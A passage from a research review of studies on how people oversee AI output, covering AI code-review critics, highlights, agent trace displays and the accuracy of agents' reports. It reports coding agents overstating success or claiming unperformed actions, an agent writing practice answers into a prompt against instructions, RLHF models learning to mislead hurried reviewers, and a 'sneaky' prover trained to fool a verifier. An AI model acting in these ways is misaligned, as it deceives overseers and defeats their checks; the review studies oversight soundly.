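| All issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Total time (average) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence in the review (1 to 5) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT's review led developers to report more issues, but no more of the planted flaws. The extra issues were mostly minor. Two other developers rated severity on a scale from 1 to 3, giving the planted flaws an average of 2.2 and ChatGPT's additional issues an average of 1.6. One planted flaw that ChatGPT missed made a program use base 8 instead of base 16 when converting numbers to hexadecimal.

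Neither kind of AI review saved time. The increases in the table aren't statistically significant, but they make a large saving unlikely. Developers still had to read each comment and compare it with the code, even when every comment was right.

A randomised trial at Meta, described in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), found a similar drawback. An AI system read reviewers' comments and wrote code to fix the problems they described. Showing these fixes to reviewers increased the time they spent looking at each change by 5.5%, because they felt responsible for checking the AI's code as well as their colleague's. The slowdown disappeared when Meta collapsed the fixes on reviewers' screens and displayed them only to the programmer making the correction, who may be better able to use them.

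Developers may still want AI comments. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar tried one tool that showed an AI review at the start and another that answered questions on request. They generally preferred the first, though their preference depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Preference is weak evidence of benefit, since people in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment did best when the AI was wrong if they were using the designs they liked least.

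The critics have improved a great deal since these experiments. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, tested AI reviewers on 1,000 changes to open-source software, each containing a bug that people had found and fixed. The best reviewer, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, named the bug in one of its top five comments 71.9% of the time. About five months earlier, the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was 47.7%.

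The best AI reviewer also caught 64.2% of the bugs that people had noticed only after accepting the change, so a critic this good could catch bugs that human reviewers miss. But results were up to 25.5% worse on private company code, where finding a bug more often requires knowledge of the rest of the project. Comments in the code also misled some AI reviewers.

Yang and colleagues checked only whether the comments included the known bug. The other comments could have been useful or invented, so the benchmark doesn't show whether critics now raise fewer false alarms. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) shows an earlier version of this problem. It compared ChatGPT with human reviewers on 179 code changes. ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the improvements people had suggested. It also raised many other issues, about 40% of which were meaningful.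 The 10% isn't comparable to the 71.9%, because human reviewers' suggestions include matters of taste as well as bugs. The low overlap suggests that people and AI notice different things, which is a reason to use both.

### Choosing what to highlight

A highlight takes less time to read than a critique, and it contains no argument that could mislead the reviewer. But the system still needs a way to score each part of its output. Suppose a chatbot gives a car's cargo space with the rear seats up when the user asked for the space with them folded down. The table describes four ways of deciding whether to highlight the number.

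| Method | What the system highlights | When it would miss the error |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Words or numbers that the model considered unlikely as it wrote them | The model was confident in the wrong figure |
| Predicted editing | Parts that people are likely to change | People usually overlook this mistake |
| Disagreement between samples | Parts that change when the model answers again | The model makes the same mistake every time |
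| Factuality score | Claims that a separate checker finds doubtful | The checker finds a source with the seats-up figure and accepts it |

Language models assign a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) they might write next. Using these probabilities takes little extra computation because the model has already calculated them. However, a low probability may mean only that there were many good ways to continue. For example, a programmer can give a new variable almost any name, so the name a model chooses may have a low probability without being wrong.

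Comparing samples takes more compute because the model has to answer several times. Jain and colleagues used this method on whole sentences, but a designer could apply it to individual claims and highlight those where the answers disagree. The last method requires scores like the verdicts that Jain and colleagues' fact-checker gave on each claim.

### Highlights in AI-written code

*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of choosing which tokens to highlight in machine-written code. Thirty programmers at a technology company each had to correct three pieces of faulty code from Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. They had ten minutes for each piece and could run tests on their code. One piece had no highlights, one had low-probability tokens highlighted, and one had tokens highlighted that people were likely to edit.

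To predict the edits, the researchers had six other programmers correct each piece of code beforehand, then highlighted the tokens that at least four of them had changed. Both methods highlighted about the same amount of text.

| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Likely edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time (average) | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Ran out of time | 70% | 70% | 44% |
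| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | Not applicable | 74% | 35% |

Highlighting low-probability tokens had no measurable benefit. Many of the highlights were on correct code, such as the word that begins a function, and one programmer reported ignoring them because there were so many. With highlights on likely edits, programmers were significantly faster than with highlights on low-probability tokens, and added significantly less code than with no highlights. The differences in tests passed were not significant.

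The likely-edit highlights were close to an answer key because they came from people who had already corrected the same code. A real system would have to predict edits to code that nobody had corrected, perhaps by learning from records of past edits, and its highlights would be less accurate. The experiment shows what good highlights could achieve, but not that a system can produce them.

Programmers rated even these highlights only about 4 out of 7 for usefulness. They said they could see where to look, but not whether to delete something, add something or rewrite the whole line. They would have learned this from a critique, but they would have had more to read and the diagnosis might have been wrong.

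### Coloured marks in AI search answers

Token probabilities worked better in an experiment on shopping. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked people to choose which of two cars had more cargo space for its length (*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, 2023; later published as *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, 2025).

In the first experiment, 90 people used either a search engine or an AI search tool based on GPT-3.5. The AI tool cut the average time from 3.4 minutes to 1.6. On four routine comparisons, accuracy was similar, at 92% with the search engine and 95% with the AI. The fifth comparison included a car for which the AI often gave the cargo space with the seats up. On that comparison, 93% of people with the search engine chose correctly, compared with 47% with the AI. The two groups rated their tools about equally reliable.

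In the second experiment, 120 people, split into three groups, used an AI tool. One group saw numbers marked in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less. Another saw the same red marks, plus green marks on the more probable numbers. The third saw no colours.

| | No marks | Red only | Red and green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI's first answer was likely to be wrong | 26% | 53% | 58% |

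The marks roughly doubled accuracy because they led more people to ask a second question. Among people who had asked the AI for the whole comparison at once, 15 of 31 with marks followed up on the difficult comparison, compared with 2 of 19 without marks. The extra questions took some time. On the two routine comparisons, where the AI was usually right, accuracy was high and similar in all three groups, so the marks don't seem to have made people reject good answers.

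The conditions were also favourable, because the researchers gave the AI the true measurements for everything except the first question about the difficult comparison. Its wrong numbers therefore usually appeared in red, and asking again produced the right ones. Even so, more than 40% of the people who saw the marks chose the wrong car. The experiment didn't test whether marking a wrong number green would make people more confident in it.

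Token probabilities may also work better for numbers than for code. There are many correct ways to write a function but only one correct figure for a particular measurement, so a low probability on a figure is more likely to reflect real doubt about the fact.

Marks on specific numbers seem to work better than general disclaimers, which give the reader no reason to check one sentence before another. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on how people respond to AI errors and found the weakest and most mixed results for general warnings. In one experiment, telling medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how often they took its advice on diagnoses. Descriptions of where a particular AI tends to fail were more promising.

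### Errors that no flag marks

A flag can help reviewers find the error it marks while making other errors harder to find. Radiologists missed more cancers when an AI left them unmarked, and results from code review are partly consistent with this.

In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT's review named 42% of the planted flaws. If developers had kept all of these and found half of the rest, the same rate as without help, their final reviews would have included about 71% of the flaws, but the actual median was 50%. Taken at face value, these figures imply that developers found only about one in seven of the flaws that ChatGPT had missed.

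That estimate combines an average with a median. The number may be low because developers searched less once they had a list of problems, or because ChatGPT named the easy flaws and left the hard ones, which people would have missed anyway. Comparing how often each group found the flaws ChatGPT missed would distinguish between these explanations.

Other results suggest that developers did search less. They contributed about 4.7 issues of their own when they started from ChatGPT's review, compared with 7.7 without it, though ChatGPT had already listed some of the issues they would have found. Across all the programs, developers without an AI review commented on 484 different lines of code, and those with ChatGPT's review on 371. Each developer covered about as many lines either way, but those with the AI review tended to choose the same lines as each other, so a second reviewer would probably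 add less.

A better critic reduces this problem but does not remove it. Suppose a critic identifies 72% of bugs, as the best one did in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, and reviewers accept all its correct comments but find only one in seven of the bugs it misses. Together they would find about 76%, far more than the 50% that Tufano and colleagues' developers found alone. But the reviewers would add only four percentage points, and every bug they missed would be one the critic had also missed. The figures come from different kinds of code, so this is only an illustration, but it resembles the result for CriticGPT, where people removed false alarms and rarely added anything.

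Highlights had no such effect in Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiment. Judging by their averages, programmers left unchanged about 87% of the code outside the likely-edit highlights, whether or not they could see the highlights. One probable reason is that the programmers could run tests to see whether something was still wrong.

Neither the highlights nor the tests exposed one error in the code for converting numbers to base 7. The code added an unwanted zero to every result. Deleting the highlighted zero made it pass all the tests, but it then failed on one unusual input. Three of the nine programmers with likely-edit highlights submitted code with this error, as did three of the ten with low-probability highlights and two of the eleven with none. The numbers are too small to show a difference. Those with likely-edit highlights submitted it sooner, after an average of 6.8 minutes compared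 with 7.5 for those with no highlights.

A missing critique also doesn't mean that the AI would rate the output as sound. Saunders and colleagues found that their models could often identify a poor summary without being able to explain what was wrong with it. A system could tell reviewers that an output may be poor even when it has no specific criticism. But McAleese and colleagues found that critics can also catch specific bugs in code that an overall judgment misses. They trained models to judge whether someone had tampered with a program, and in the tenth of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. Reviewers therefore can't safely rely on either an overall score or a list of comments to decide to skip the rest of an output.

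Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's review only after the reviewer has finished their own. This would keep the first search independent and still let the AI add what the person missed, but it would not save time, and they did not test it. They also describe an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which 85 people reviewed code with or without existing comments. The comments helped people find specific types of bug that they would otherwise have overlooked. A comment can therefore direct attention to a kind of mistake as well as to a line of code, so a critic might help more by naming a mistake that could recur elsewhere than by marking one instance of it.

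## User studies of summaries and displays of an agent's steps

An AI agent works towards a goal by taking actions, such as opening web pages, editing files and running programs. The record of these steps, called a trace, can help a reviewer check work that would be hard to judge from the output alone. For example, if an agent reports how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium, the reviewer may need the trace to see which ticket prices the agent used.

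*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) describes three records that a coding agent leaves: the plan it stated, the log of its actions, and its final report. The agent writes the plan and the report, while the software that runs the agent records the log. A trace may also include comments on each action and, for web-browsing agents, screenshots.

The coding sessions in their data averaged about 65 actions each, and longer jobs can take hundreds. Reading every action could take longer than doing the task by hand, so the record has to be condensed somewhat, but the final reports referred to only about one action in eleven.

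### Ways to condense a trace

Suppose an agent has to work out how much two adults and two young children would save with annual passes if they visited the aquarium four times a year. The table shows how five kinds of display might present its work.

| Form | What the reviewer might see | What the reviewer could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Step summaries | "Found the ticket prices on the aquarium's website" | The prices vary from day to day |
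| Flowchart | Boxes for finding the ticket prices, finding the pass price and comparing them | The agent guessed a price that it couldn't find |
| Citations | An answer with key words linked to screenshots | Relevant information on pages without a link |
| Requirements and assumptions | "Pass price found", with a tick; "assumes the family lives outside Washington State" | An assumption missing from the list |
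| Timeline | How long the agent spent searching, reading and calculating | Whether it did any of these correctly |

Flowcharts and timelines show the agent's work in order, while a list of the task's requirements shows whether the answer meets each one.

### Errors missed with the standard display

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that can browse the web and run code. The first study used the aquarium question. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who were familiar with AI agents. Magentic-UI's standard display contains the plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, screenshots and the final answer.

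In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could correct the agent as it worked. The result was still wrong in one of nine completed attempts to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetizers, and ten of twelve attempts at the aquarium question. The participant with the wrong pizza order had read in the log that the cart contained three items and believed it, although the browser showed two.

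On the aquarium question, the agent's most common mistake was to estimate the youth price when it couldn't find it, which happened in six attempts. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. The agent also assumed the family lived outside Washington State. Only two participants noticed this, one because the agent asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

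Participants found the display long and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final answer and opened the trace only if something seemed wrong. This saves time, but an answer based on an estimated price can look as plausible as one based on a real price.

The study had no alternative display for comparison, so it can't show how many of the errors better presentation would have prevented. Some answers also depended on what the participant wanted. For example, three people noticed that ticket prices changed daily and wanted to use different prices: the average, the highest or the weekend price.

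### Three trial designs

In the second study, the researchers tried a flowchart, a short text with citations, and a list of requirements and assumptions. They made the displays by hand and linked each to annotated screenshots. The full trace was also always available. Participants, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, had to decide whether the agent's answers were correct.

| | Flowchart | Citations | Requirements and assumptions |
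|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements when the answer was wrong (of 23) | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Correct judgements when the answer was right (of 12) | 11 | 10 | 12 |
| Average time | 6.5 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 8.7 minutes |
| Average preference rank (lower is better) | 2.75 | 2.17 | 2.08 |

The list of requirements and assumptions did best, but on wrong answers it led the flowchart by only six judgements. Each design also had its own three tasks, so the list may have had easier ones. Participants spent longer with the list and used it alongside the original trace more often, eight times versus four for the flowchart and two for the citations. This extra effort may explain some of the errors they found.

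Participants liked the standard display least, giving it an average rank of 3.00. But when eight of them ranked the displays by how well they supported checking, the standard one came first because of its detail.

### How a reasonable process misled reviewers

When participants accepted a wrong answer, the most common reason they gave was that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. Another wrote that the steps seemed logical, "so I would believe it is correct".

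Looking at the process did reveal some errors. One participant saw that the agent had never checked whether the writer of a review had a child, which was one of the criteria. A flowchart can expose a missing step, but it is less useful when the agent does the right step badly. A box labelled "find ticket prices" looks the same whether the agent found the prices or guessed a price. This may be why participants caught the fewest errors with the flowchart.

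Evidence could be falsely reassuring too. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the display had supporting evidence for every criterion they could think of. Several people didn't open all the screenshots for a piece of evidence. Another participant pointed out that citations let them check the sources the agent had used but not the ones it had ignored. Participants praised the list of assumptions for showing where the agent could have made a different choice.

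### Faster checking and false confidence

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full trace. Selecting a requirement took the reader to the relevant text and screenshots. A green tick meant that the answer met the requirement, a yellow question mark that this was unknown, and a red cross that the evidence contradicted it.

Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the standard display. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could search the web and had a soft limit of five minutes per answer.

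The researchers reported the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. For example, when participants accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 3.64 out of 7 with the standard display and 4.82 with the new one. The difference of 1.18 is about 0.88 standard deviations, which the correction reduces to 0.85. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

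| | Standard display | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time, all answers | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when people found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when they found an error | 3.5 | 4.2 | 0.37 | −0.41 to 1.23 |
| Confidence when they missed an error | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |
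| Confidence when they accepted a right answer | 5.0 | 4.7 | −0.23 | −0.84 to 0.35 |

These averages imply that participants found 13 of the 24 errors with each display. Accuracy rose slightly with the new interface only because participants rejected no correct answers, compared with two with the standard display.

Participants who found an error did so 41 seconds faster with the new interface, but the confidence interval includes zero. Across all answers, the difference was only 12 seconds.

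The change in confidence could matter more. With the standard display, participants were much less confident in the wrong answers they accepted than in the right ones, so a colleague could have used low ratings to decide which answers to recheck. With the new interface, they were about equally confident in both. This result depends on only 11 missed errors per display. Its confidence interval barely excludes zero and is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the 22 judgements as independent although they came from at most 12 people.

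The green ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers marked the requirements according to the trace, so the interface showed a tick even when the agent wrongly claimed to have met one. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easiest to verify, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

Many participants used the web to do the task themselves, which may have made accuracy with the two displays more similar. Several said they wouldn't make that much effort in everyday life, so the study may not show how the displays would compare in ordinary use.

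### Displays that made traces easier to understand

Other displays have produced clearer gains when people answered questions about a trace. *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's work as a flow diagram, with larger symbols for actions that took longer and red for actions that failed. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about what an agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it. They used VibeTrace for half the questions and a coding tool's ordinary log for the other half. They were right 95% of the time and took an average of 44.0 seconds per question with VibeTrace, compared with 76% and 99.7 seconds with the log.

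In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested an interface with a timeline, a feed that visually separates types of action, and previews of the agent's files. Eight people answered 14 or 15 questions about each of two agent runs, using AgentGUI for one run and an ordinary dashboard for the other. With AgentGUI, accuracy was 93% and questions took 90 seconds on average, compared with 80% and 145 seconds with the dashboard. Participants also reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with AgentGUI.

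With only eight participants, one poor result can noticeably change the average. One person scored 50% with the dashboard, and without that score its average would have been about 84%. The time saving is more convincing because it appeared in all five types of question. It was largest for questions about the agent's output files and how the agent had divided its time. The dashboard gave only timestamps for each message, which probably explains why a timeline was quicker to use.

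*XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) reported an even larger improvement from a display that combined a diagram with an explanation and suggested fixes. Ten software developers identified the cause of a failure 89% of the time with this display, compared with 42% with the raw trace. But they knew that the agent had failed, and the explanation named a cause, so they had much less to work out. Each person also saw only one failure in each format, so the evidence is weaker than the large difference makes it seem.

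*ReTrace* (2025) measured understanding more directly. Participants wrote better summaries of an AI model's reasoning strategy when they saw its reasoning as a diagram than when they read it as raw text.

### Finding information and finding errors

These results don't conflict with those from Magentic-UI, because answering a question about a trace is a different task from judging whether the agent's work is correct. A reader who is asked how long an agent spent training a model knows what to look for, and the trace contains the answer. Zhao and colleagues even told participants where to find the relevant information. A reviewer deciding whether to accept an answer doesn't know whether any step is wrong, let alone which one.

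VibeTrace's questions about errors were closer to a reviewer's work, but its display flags failed actions in red. In one of the paper's examples, a user opened three red steps and learned that a search tool had reached its usage limit and that the agent lacked the tool it needed to save files. The software could flag these failures because they produced error messages. If an agent uses the wrong aquarium price, there may be no error message, and the step would then look like any other.

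The trace may also lack the information a reviewer needs. If the agent never looked up the price for Washington residents, reading its trace more carefully won't reveal that price. The reviewer has to suspect that a different price exists and look for it elsewhere. The search model described earlier doesn't cover this case, because in that model more checking always improves the chance of finding an error. Participants in the Magentic-UI studies wanted displays to show what the agent had failed to find and what other options it had.

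In one run from Zhao and colleagues' study, an agent was asked to improve a prompt for answering medical questions. Against its instructions, it wrote the answers to the practice questions into the prompt, which then scored 100% on those questions but 42% on the test. A reviewer could read the trace and correctly state how long the agent had worked and which files it had produced without noticing the cheating. The study measured how well people answered questions about the runs, not whether they would have noticed such a problem unprompted.

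In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people short pieces of AI reasoning in six formats and tested their understanding with questions about the structure of the reasoning. In a separate task, participants looked for errors that the researchers had planted. The table shows four of the formats.

| | Plain steps | Plan, then steps | Smaller problems | General template, then steps |
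|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported a change in approach | 58% | 60% | 56% | 64% |
| Located the planted error | 95.5% | 57.1% | 90.5% | 52.2% |
| Reported an error in correct reasoning | 7.7% | 19.2% | 20.8% | 17.4% |
| Chose the format as their favourite | 22% | 26% | 22% | 14% |

People who saw a plan first were slightly more likely to report a change in approach than those who saw plain steps, but much less likely to locate the error. The plan was the most popular format.

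The evidence has limits. Each person judged each format once in the error task, so the differences in false alarms amount to only a few answers. Only the last two formats included errors in factual questions, which makes comparisons with the others less reliable. The reasoning averaged about four steps, far fewer than in most agent traces.

None of these studies measured both skills on long agent traces with the same display, so differences in tasks and comparison displays could partly explain the contrast between Magentic-UI and the other systems. The Magentic-UI study was also too small to rule out a substantial improvement in accuracy.

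### Generic checks and tests aimed at the defect

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied what people do when nothing flags an error. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each oversaw a coding agent on six short tasks. On two of the tasks, the agent's code had a silent defect, meaning it broke a requirement but passed the automatic checks. Participants knew that these checks covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

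Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with usable results, or 39%. On other tasks, the agent's code failed the automatic checks and a comment described the problem. Participants readily identified these failures, but they couldn't move on until the code passed.

One silent defect was in a program that calculated how much gym members owed. It ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the example supplied with the task nor testing a cancelled charge would necessarily expose this. An effective test would be to enter a charge and an equal refund, then check that the balance is zero.

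The table shows how far participants got in checking for silent defects.

| Stage | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond running the automatic checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed the other two defects without a targeted test. In 23 tasks, they made only generic checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. Almost everyone did some checking, so a record of their activity would have made the review look more thorough than it was. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise what it meant.

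Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether the code was correct. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time was a better guide. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes when they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't, though they probably spent some of the extra time making the repair.

The study is larger than the Magentic-UI studies, but its 39% success rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose. Participants fixed the billing defect in nine of 12 attempts. They fixed another defect, which wrongly merged back-to-back gym classes, in only one of 12.

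Participants improved after completing three tasks and seeing their results. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. They did some extra checking in about 92% of tasks in both rounds, but recognised the defect in 31% of tasks in the first and 54% in the second. Feedback may have helped them choose and interpret tests, but they had also had more practice.

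A visible failure may also have made people more careful, though only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had contained a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came between the two. Those 11 tasks came from six people, so this is weak evidence that the effect fades.

Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that future systems could show which requirements the automatic checks haven't covered and help people design tests for them. In the billing task, such a system might warn that no check had confirmed that the program subtracts refunds. The researchers have not tested this idea.

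## Whether a system's account of its own work is accurate

A reviewer who reads only an agent's final report can't notice a problem the report leaves out, and may believe a claim the agent had no basis for. Researchers have measured both omissions and unfounded claims in the reports of coding agents, which they can compare with a log of what the agents did. In October 2026, OpenAI also described an agent that had falsely denied one of its own actions.

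### What the reports leave out

The finding that reports refer to about one action in eleven comes from SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions that developers recorded while working on their own projects. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed 5,851 of these sessions, containing about 356,000 actions. They used a language model to list the claims in each final report. Software matched each claim that named a file or command to the first action involving that file or command. The researchers then prompted the model to match most of the remaining claims. On average, 90.6% of the actions in a session matched no claim.

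That figure sounds worse than it is, partly because the method matched each claim to at most one action. A sentence about editing ten files would count as covering only one edit. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims, so a typical report could cover at most about 7% of the actions. Many of the missing actions were also routine steps, such as opening a file, that a reviewer may not need to know about.

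In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured something closer to what a reviewer needs. They had an agent work on 37 software problems in four stages: investigating, fixing, testing and assessing the remaining risk. After each stage, a model picked out facts from the full record, such as failed attempts and unresolved risks, and wrote questions about them. A model then tried to answer the 4,799 questions from different parts of the record.

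| What the reading model saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The user's instructions and the agent's reports | 52.0% |
| Everything displayed in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record, including the agent's reasoning | 92.7% |

The agent answered 93.6% of the questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. It could therefore have supplied most of the missing information, but a reviewer would have had to know what to ask. In one case, the agent had discovered that a password change could cause a server error when the user next connected from another device, but its progress reports didn't explain this.

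The gap remained in the 30 tasks where the final code passed hidden tests. In those tasks, the reading model answered 57% of the last stage's questions from the reports and 92% from the full record. The gap was about as large, 55% against 91%, on questions that two models, one of them the reading model, both judged relevant to a supervisor's decisions. But models did all the reading and judged what was relevant, so the study measures what information the reports contain, not what a person would notice in them.

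Two people examined a sample of the facts that the reading model had failed to recover from the reports, and attributed 55% to 59% of the gap to things that the agent had mentioned in too little detail rather than left out. For example, one report mentioned a test with a fake database program, but not that the agent had written two test scripts with different purposes. Adding another bare mention of such facts didn't help the model answer. Adding supporting details raised its score by 19 percentage points more than a bare mention did, although the researchers could see the correct answers when they chose the details.

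### Claims that go beyond the record

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared 435 reports from SWE-chat with the records of the work and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them (37%). They counted a claim as unfaithful if the record contradicted it or if it went further than the record could support, so some of these claims may have been true. They left claims unresolved when evidence was missing, so they could also have missed some false ones.

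To find out what kinds of claims agents get wrong, the researchers studied 339 claims that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. In 69% of these, the agent had overstated its success, often by describing real work as achieving more than it had.

| What the agent reported | What the record showed |
|---|---|
| A code check was "all clean" | The check had run, but the saved line of output didn't say whether it had found errors |
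| The new version was "deployed and healthy" | The healthy result belonged to an older version |
| A plugin should "start normally" | It had passed a test with a simulated client, and then hung in the real program |
| The work was "done" | 225 tests had passed, but the agent had sent the code to the wrong place |

These cases overrepresent errors that users can notice, so the 69% may not hold for unfaithful claims in general. Even a caught error takes time to resolve. After a challenge, the agent spent an average of 12.7 minutes (median 5.6) responding and running tools, not counting the time users spent reading and thinking.

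Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found similar claims in their sample. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched the test files, and another reported sending changes to a remote server when its log contained no such action. They suggest that the agents may have believed what they reported.

They also tested whether reports drift towards what an agent had planned to do. They reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of action types, then calculated how much of the report's sequence appeared in the same order in each of the other two. Suppose an agent plans to read, write and run tests, but reads and then writes twice, and its report describes writing and running tests. All of the report matches the plan and half of it matches the log. Subtracting the log match from the plan match gives a score of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A positive score means that the report is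 closer to the plan than to the log.

The median drift score was zero, so reports had no general tendency to follow the plan. But the score rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55. This is worrying because reviewers most need an accurate report when the work hasn't gone as planned. The way drift is measured may explain some of this correlation. If a log contains few types of action, both the plan and the report will match it poorly, which raises both the measured departure from the plan and the drift score. Adjusting for the lengths of the three sequences made little difference, but that doesn't rule out this problem.

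A short or incomplete report is also only a weak sign of problems in the work. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, the share of unreported actions was only 1.6 percentage points higher than in other sessions.

### Training for approval

Training on people's ratings can reward errors that the raters overlook, which is why OpenAI built CriticGPT. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict the ratings, then train the AI system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The system might therefore learn to make its mistakes more convincing.

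*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with small models of the time. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. Reviewers had three minutes with the passage to decide whether the answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and reviewers with programming experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. The researchers used two reward models for the passage questions and, for the programs, simulated a hurried reviewer by rewarding code that passed the two easiest tests.

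The table shows how often reviewers accepted wrong outputs, using only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, ratings of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

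After training, reviewers' overall approval rose by 6 to 14 points, while the share of correct outputs barely changed. Reviewers used the full three minutes on the passages both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. The trained model sometimes invented statistics or picked real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test a reviewer wrote.

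The experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary RLHF than it first appeared. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model did not receive the passages at all. Training under these conditions can make a model's answers more convincing but not more accurate.

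They repeated one version of the passage training with a newer model and gave both models the full text. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original training. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages short again, accuracy remained close to chance, so access to the text accounts for most of the improvement. The code had also cut short the programming model's instructions in about a third of cases, but they didn't retrain that model or repeat the tests with human reviewers.

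Wen and colleagues defend the design in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argue that many developers truncate long inputs, and that a reward model without the passage resembles a person who has no time to read it. The comparison is imperfect because their own reviewers had the passage. Their experiments with human reviewers still show that training can make wrong answers much harder to catch in a hurry, but they can't show how often this happens when the model has the information it needs to answer correctly.

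A more basic problem with human approval as a training signal may be that people's choices don't reflect settled judgments about quality. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) secretly swapped people's stated preferences between pieces of text, and they failed to notice 91% of the swaps.

### Training for checkability

Developers can instead reward a model for writing answers that are easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. A strong model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a weak model, the verifier, judged them. In the main experiments, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's training compute. The training went as follows:

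1. The prover wrote several solutions to each problem, some of them wrong.
2. The researchers trained the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using the known answers.
3. They trained the prover in two roles. In the "helpful" role, they rewarded correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, they rewarded wrong solutions that convinced it.
4. They added the new solutions to the verifier's training data and began another round.

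The reward depended on how the verifier's score for a solution compared with the average score for the same problem and role. Any solution at or below the average received a penalty of 1. A helpful solution that scored 0.4 above the average earned 0.4 if it was correct and lost 0.4 if it was wrong, while a sneaky solution with the same score earned 0.4 if it was wrong and lost 0.4 if it was correct. The prover therefore couldn't do well by being correct but hard to follow.

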